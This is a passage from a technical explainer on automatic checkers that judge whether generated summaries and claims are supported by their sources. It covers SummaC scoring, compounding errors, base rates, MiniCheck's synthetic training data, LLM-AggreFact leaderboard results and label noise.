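|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that article sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, the score is

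score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ.

Each summary sentence gets its maximum score across the article's sentences, because one supporting sentence is enough. The overall score is the average of these maximums, because every summary sentence needs support. Here it is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence lacks support.

Laban and colleagues used six collections of news summaries to measure the benefit of comparing a few sentences at a time instead of whole texts. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound summaries accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. A model trained only on MultiNLI scored 56.4% with whole texts, 71.2% when it compared single summary sentences with pairs of article sentences, and 73.5% when a small trained component replaced the maximum score. The researchers chose a separate cut-off score for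 each collection using labelled examples, which someone checking a new kind of text wouldn't have.

Training data can make up for much of the same loss. Another model, trained on both MultiNLI and the fact-checking collection VitaminC, scored 72.1% on whole texts. Splitting the texts and using the trained component raised this only to 74.7%. This suggests that models do worse on long premises partly because they were trained on short ones.

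The formula averages sentence scores, so a single error has little effect on the result. If nine sentences in a summary scored 0.985 and one scored 0.04, the average would be 0.89, close to the score of a sound summary. Using the lowest sentence score instead would reveal the error, but then one misjudged sentence could give a sound text a low score. Sentence-by-sentence comparison also fails when a claim combines facts from different parts of the source, because no single source sentence entails it.

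Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, compared both ways of combining scores using a newer classifier trained on MultiNLI and two other collections. They measured AUC, the probability that a checker gives a random faulty text a higher suspicion score than a random sound one. On summaries, the classifier's AUC was 0.567 using only the first 800 characters of the source, barely better than guessing. Comparing every summary sentence with every 800-character section raised the AUC to 0.633 with the lowest sentence score and 0.683 with the average, but took about twenty times as many comparisons. The same classifier reached 0.795 on short answers to questions, so performance on one kind of generated text is a poor guide to performance on another.

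### How errors accumulate

Suppose a checker is right about 92% of separate claims, which is about the accuracy of Huang's best classifier on whole SNLI hypotheses. If its errors are independent, the probability that it judges ten claims correctly is

0.92¹⁰ = 0.43.

Many texts have more than ten claims. *MiniCheck* cites a set of generated biographies with 26 to 41 atomic claims each in only 110 to 150 words. At 92% accuracy, the chance of judging all of them correctly is 11% for 26 claims and 3% for 41. For a 90% chance of judging just ten claims correctly, the checker would need 98.9% accuracy on each.

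Real errors are not independent, because a checker that misreads "may" in one sentence will probably misread it in the next. Its mistakes cluster in some texts and are absent from others, so the chance of a perfect result is higher than 43%, but the average stays at 0.8 mistakes for every ten claims.

Errors also accumulate within a single judgement when a program searches the source for support. In one of Laban and colleagues' collections, the articles averaged 33 sentences. If a classifier had a 1% chance of wrongly finding support in each sentence, independently of the others, it would find false support in at least one of the 33 sentences 28% of the time. This is a reason to use all the scores for a claim, as the trained component in SummaC does, instead of only the highest.

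### When unsupported claims are rare

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested two commercial checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of claims paired with source documents. Each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. Suppose someone uses such a checker on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
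|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 33.5 | 16.5 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 104.5 | 845.5 | 950 |
| All claims | 138 | 862 | 1,000 |

Only 33.5 of the 138 alarms, or 24%, are correct. Most are false because the checker wrongly flags 11% of supported claims, which are nineteen times as common as unsupported ones. Plain accuracy is misleading here because the checker's 87.9% is lower than the 95% that a program would get by accepting every claim.

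If *u* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *a* the share of supported claims that it accepts, the share of alarms that are right is

*uc* / (*uc* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)).

In MultiNLI, *u*, the share of unsupported claims, is about two thirds, and 92% of the same checker's alarms would be correct. If *u* were 5%, the checker would have to accept 96.5% of supported claims for half of its alarms to be correct.

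The actual share of unsupported claims varies widely between kinds of text. The next table applies the formula to Hobbs and Hinson's figures for one of the two commercial checkers on five of the benchmark's datasets.

| Dataset | Claims unsupported | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 8% | 92.7% | 78.9% | 48% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 10% | 97.4% | 36.8% | 62% |
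| ExpertQA | 20% | 70.1% | 51.3% | 30% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 49% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75% |
| REVEAL | 77% | 95.2% | 80.8% | 98% |

The AggreFact-CNN row, which covers news summaries, shows the opposite risk. The checker raised few false alarms but missed 36 of the 57 unsupported summaries.

Current language models may make fewer unsupported claims than the 5% in the example. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard by the company Vectara, which measures how often models hallucinate when they summarise documents. The latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had rates from 6.5% to 19.2%. If those are shares of summaries with an error, and each summary makes ten independent claims, even the highest rate means that only about 2% of claims are unsupported. About one alarm in nine would then be right. A checker's alarms therefore become less trustworthy as models make fewer unsupported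 claims, even if the checker stays the same.

### Training a checker for the task

MultiNLI and similar collections contain few examples of a long document with a sentence that is almost right, and people's labels for real errors are expensive. The researchers behind *MiniCheck* therefore had language models build training examples. One of their two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote:

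1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when a reader combines them.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the remaining material doesn't support the claim, this becomes an unsupported example.

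For the claim "The museum reopened in May", the two sentences might be "The museum closed for repairs on 1 February" and "It reopened exactly three months after closing". Without the second sentence, the document is still about the museum's repairs but no longer establishes when the museum reopened. The topic and the claim are the same in both versions, so a model can't tell them apart by topic or by the kind of word clues in the hypothesis that give away labels in MultiNLI.

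The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, and the program then deletes the section's sentences one at a time and checks which parts of the summary the remaining text still supports.

The two methods produced only 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult pairs from Adversarial NLI. They tested the resulting models on the first version of LLM-AggreFact, which had ten datasets.

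| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on inference and related data | 11 billion | 1,697,000 | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5 trained on Adversarial NLI | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| SummaC without the trained component | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
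| GPT-4 | – | – | 75.3% | $107 |

The second and fourth rows use the same network, so the 13-point difference comes from the training data. A small network can learn much more about checking documents than ordinary inference pairs teach it. This is strong evidence that a high inference score and skill at checking text are separate achievements. However, 74.7% is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

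### Scores in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has eleven datasets with 29,320 test claims, covering news, meetings, Wikipedia and answers to questions. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the benchmark's task as deciding whether a document logically supports a statement. The final score is the unweighted average of the dataset scores, so the 358 claims from Wikipedia count as much as the 16,371 from RAGTruth.

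Hobbs and Hinson copied the top published scores from the leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and rechecked them on 15 November. The last row is their own system, GauntletScore, which combines the answers of three models. They founded the company that sells it. They have released its answer to every test claim, so others can verify the score, but nobody outside the company can rerun the system.

| Checker | Average | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
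|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 89.2 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 87.8 |

The five published leaders are decision models, a type introduced in 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The differences between them mean little, because all six averages lie within GauntletScore's margin of error, which is about one point either side of its score. Progress has also been slow. The checker that led when the leaderboard opened, a larger successor to MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, scored 77.4%, two points below the best score in November 2026.

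### Fluent errors that pass

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines the mistakes of a small checker that writes a short explanation before each verdict. On LLM-AggreFact, its most common mistake was accepting claims because they reused the document's wording, followed by failing to combine evidence from several places. Very short explanations tended to go with false acceptances, possibly because the checker stopped once it found a matching phrase.

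Invented content can share more words with the source than correct content does. This tended to happen in Faujdar and Kadvani's test, which used answers that ChatGPT had made up to sound plausible. For questions and dialogue, Faujdar and Kadvani therefore had to treat high overlap as a sign of error. A checker that treated overlap as a sign of support would do worse than guessing on such texts.

GauntletScore caught errors in news summaries that one commercial checker missed. Most were single wrong details in otherwise accurate text, such as two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer whom the article never names. AI agents sorted these errors and no person checked the sorting, so it is only a rough guide. Hobbs and Hinson also describe an AI-drafted outreach message of their own that credited an attorney with winning an appeal he had only written about. It read naturally, and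 they sent it before anyone noticed the error.

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, had language models plant small errors by turning forecasts into facts ("The company forecast growth" became "The company grew"), shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", reversing causes and effects, or adding a detail that the document doesn't contain. They then asked models to name the type of error, if any, in each of 519 checked samples. Scores are averages over seven categories (six types of error and no error), so guessing would score about 14%.

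| Model | Added details | Reversed or wrong links | No error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 3% | 85% | 61% |
| o3 | 82% | 0% | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 17% | 41% | 49% |
| Bai and colleagues' own checker (Qwen) | 97% | 89% | 88% | 92% |

Classifying an error is harder than detecting it, and the models may have detected many errors that they put in the wrong category. GPT-5's low average is also partly due to false alarms, as it marked 59% of the sound samples as faulty. On an existing collection of summary errors, where it only had to separate sound summaries from faulty ones, it scored 76.5%, slightly above GPT-4o. The last row shows that training helps a great deal, but that checker was trained on errors made by the same process as the test errors, so its 92% probably overstates how well it would find other kinds of errors.

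A checker that does well on summaries from older programs may do worse on summaries from newer ones. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) sorted CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries by the age of the program that wrote them. The checkers' balanced accuracy was on average about ten points lower on summaries from the newest programs, then models such as BART and T5, than on those from the oldest. SummaC without its trained component fell from 76.3% to 63.3%. The older programs made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, while the newer ones made subtler errors. The pattern was less clear for the one-sentence XSum summaries, where some checkers did better on the newer programs.

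### How much of the gap is label noise

The gold labels for these tests contain errors too. When Tang and colleagues merged nine collections of summaries, they found 100 summaries that appeared in two collections with opposite labels, which they resolved by hand. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label LLM-AggreFact's development set, and it disagreed with the gold label on about 21% of the claims. They dropped these claims from their training data without checking which label was right, so the 21% is not an error rate for the gold labels, but it is large enough to matter. Careful people disagree about what a text supports even in single-sentence pairs.

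A simple calculation shows how far noise could go. If a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the checker's, a checker with a true balanced accuracy of *t* will have a measured score of

*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*.

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a perfect checker would score 90%, and one that scored 79.5% would have a true score of about 87%. Noise could therefore account for a sizeable part of the gap, but a checker at 87% would still wrongly flag many supported claims when unsupported ones are rare. Noise may affect ExpertQA scores most, since every leading system scores about 60% there, though its questions may also be harder.

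It is also unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between MiniCheck and the same network trained on Adversarial NLI, because both were scored against the same labels.

### Splitting, reasoning and a cheap first pass

*MiniCheck* reports no consistent benefit from splitting sentences with several claims before checking them. Splitting changed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and those of seven specialised checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2, and it required two to four times as much computation. Rewriting claims to stand alone, which is meant to restore lost antecedents, didn't help any of the checkers.

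GauntletScore's results are compatible with that finding, although they seem to point the other way. The system scored nine points higher on AggreFact-CNN than one of its component models did alone. In about half of the 15 summaries where it corrected that model, the correction depended on reading one sentence at a time. Summaries in that dataset have several sentences, so splitting them into sentences can isolate an error that a single verdict on the whole would miss, but splitting each sentence further creates more chances for a mistake. On the Wikipedia dataset, GauntletScore kept only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for that component. It often rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail.

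The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger. Rao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to write an explanation before its verdict, and it scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact. The same model trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%. But the explanations came with training examples from the benchmark's own development set, so the model had already been trained on the same eleven kinds of text. On scientific claims from another collection, it scored 64.7%, while the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 50.0%. The version without explanations scored 21.7% there, far below chance, which suggests that it had some other fault and that the comparison exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. Without any of this training, asking the model to reason lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%.

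Larger general-purpose models are not clearly more accurate than the specialised checkers, but they make different mistakes. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, a frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson don't name caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and accepted 79.7% of supported ones. In the example with 50 unsupported claims in 1,000, it would catch 40 of them, about six more than the commercial checkers, but would raise 233 alarms instead of 138. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary check.

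Small classifiers can still help decide which sentences need closer checking. MiniCheck costs less than 1/400 as much as GPT-4, so a user can run it on every sentence and send only the doubtful ones to a more expensive model or a person. In GauntletScore, two fast models settled a fifth of the claims by agreeing, with high confidence, that the document supported them, and they were right on 98.7% of these. The main benefit may be lower cost. Hobbs and Hinson cite a 2026 experiment by Do Rosario and Atef on 495 of the benchmark's claims, in which passing uncertain cases to a stronger model changed the cost more than the accuracy.

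In the example, a person who reviewed only the flagged claims would read 138 claims instead of 1,000 and find 33 or 34 of the 50 unsupported ones. They would miss the other 16 or 17, which would be among the 862 claims the checker accepted.
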